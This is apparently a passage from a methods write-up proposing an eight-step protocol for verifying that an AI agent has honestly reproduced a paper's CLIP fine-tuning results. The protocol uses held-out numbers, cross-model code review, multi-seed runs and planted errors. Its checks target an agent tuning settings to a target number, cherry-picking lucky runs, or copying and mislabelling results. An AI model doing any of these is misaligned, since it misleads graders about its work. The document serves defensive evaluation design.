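| 1. Divide the numbers | Show the agent 47.60% for untuned CLIP and 79.42% for SharpZO. Hide the ablations and the result with ResNet-50, a different image network. | Nothing yet, but it makes step 6 possible | Masking comes from Ye and colleagues; this division is suggested here |
| 2. Check the baseline | Run untuned CLIP and compare it with 47.60% before any training. | Wrong data, category names or scoring | Successful agents in Salunkhe and colleagues made similar checks |
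| 3. Test the parts | Test the slope formula on w². Check that pruning leaves 256 of the 512 numbers and that each ordinary second-stage step runs the model forwards twice. | A missing factor of 2, a broken pruning rule or hidden backpropagation | Ordinary software testing; these tests are suggested here |
| 4. Review the code | Have a model from another developer compare every formula and setting with the paper. Run both readings of anything unclear. | Wrong settings, missing steps and choices the paper leaves open | Separate review comes from Gao and Xiao; running both readings is suggested here |
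| 5. Freeze and run | Stop changing the code, then run ten seeds. Report the average, the spread and the number of versions tried. | Lucky runs and searching | Suggested here, based on blind analysis |
| 6. Use the held-out numbers | Run ResNet-50, for which the paper reports 80.77%. Then replace the pruning rule and look for a drop of about 3.3 points. | Settings tuned to one number, or a pruning rule that does nothing | Suggested here |
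| 7. Trace the results | Run everything again on a clean machine and trace each number to its run. | Copied or mislabelled results | PaperBench and RECLAIM |
| 8. Plant errors | Put about 20 known errors into the finished program, one at a time, and count the matches. | How much a match with 79.42% was worth | Suggested here |

Step 2 should give almost exactly 47.60%, because untuned CLIP involves no training and no random draws. A 5% tolerance would be far too wide here. If the result is off by several points, the agent should find out why before it starts training.

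In step 6, random variation should be too small to hide a missing pruning rule. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, ten runs of each version give a standard error of about 0.45 points for the difference in mean accuracy. That is small enough to tell a drop of 3.3 points from no drop. The true drop may be smaller than the published one, so a grader could reasonably accept a drop half the published size, as long as they decide this before seeing the result.

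Some mistakes would get through most of the steps. A program with a scaling factor of 0.05 would probably pass every numerical test, but the reviewer in step 4 could find the error by reading one line. The unclear masking formula in the second stage is harder to check, because the reviewer can't tell which version produced 79.42%. The agent should report results for both versions and say that only the authors or their code can confirm which one was used.

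Step 8 also has a weakness when the authors' code is unavailable, because the grader then has to plant errors in the new program, which may already contain an undetected error.

The computing cost is modest for a method this small. Yang and colleagues report that one forward pass of the model takes 0.0069 seconds. Their settings imply roughly 250,000 passes per training run, which take just under half an hour, plus the time to test accuracy along the way. The whole protocol needs about 60 training runs, or 30 GPU-hours. At the $2 an hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assume for a faster GPU, that would cost about $60, not counting the language models that write and review the code.
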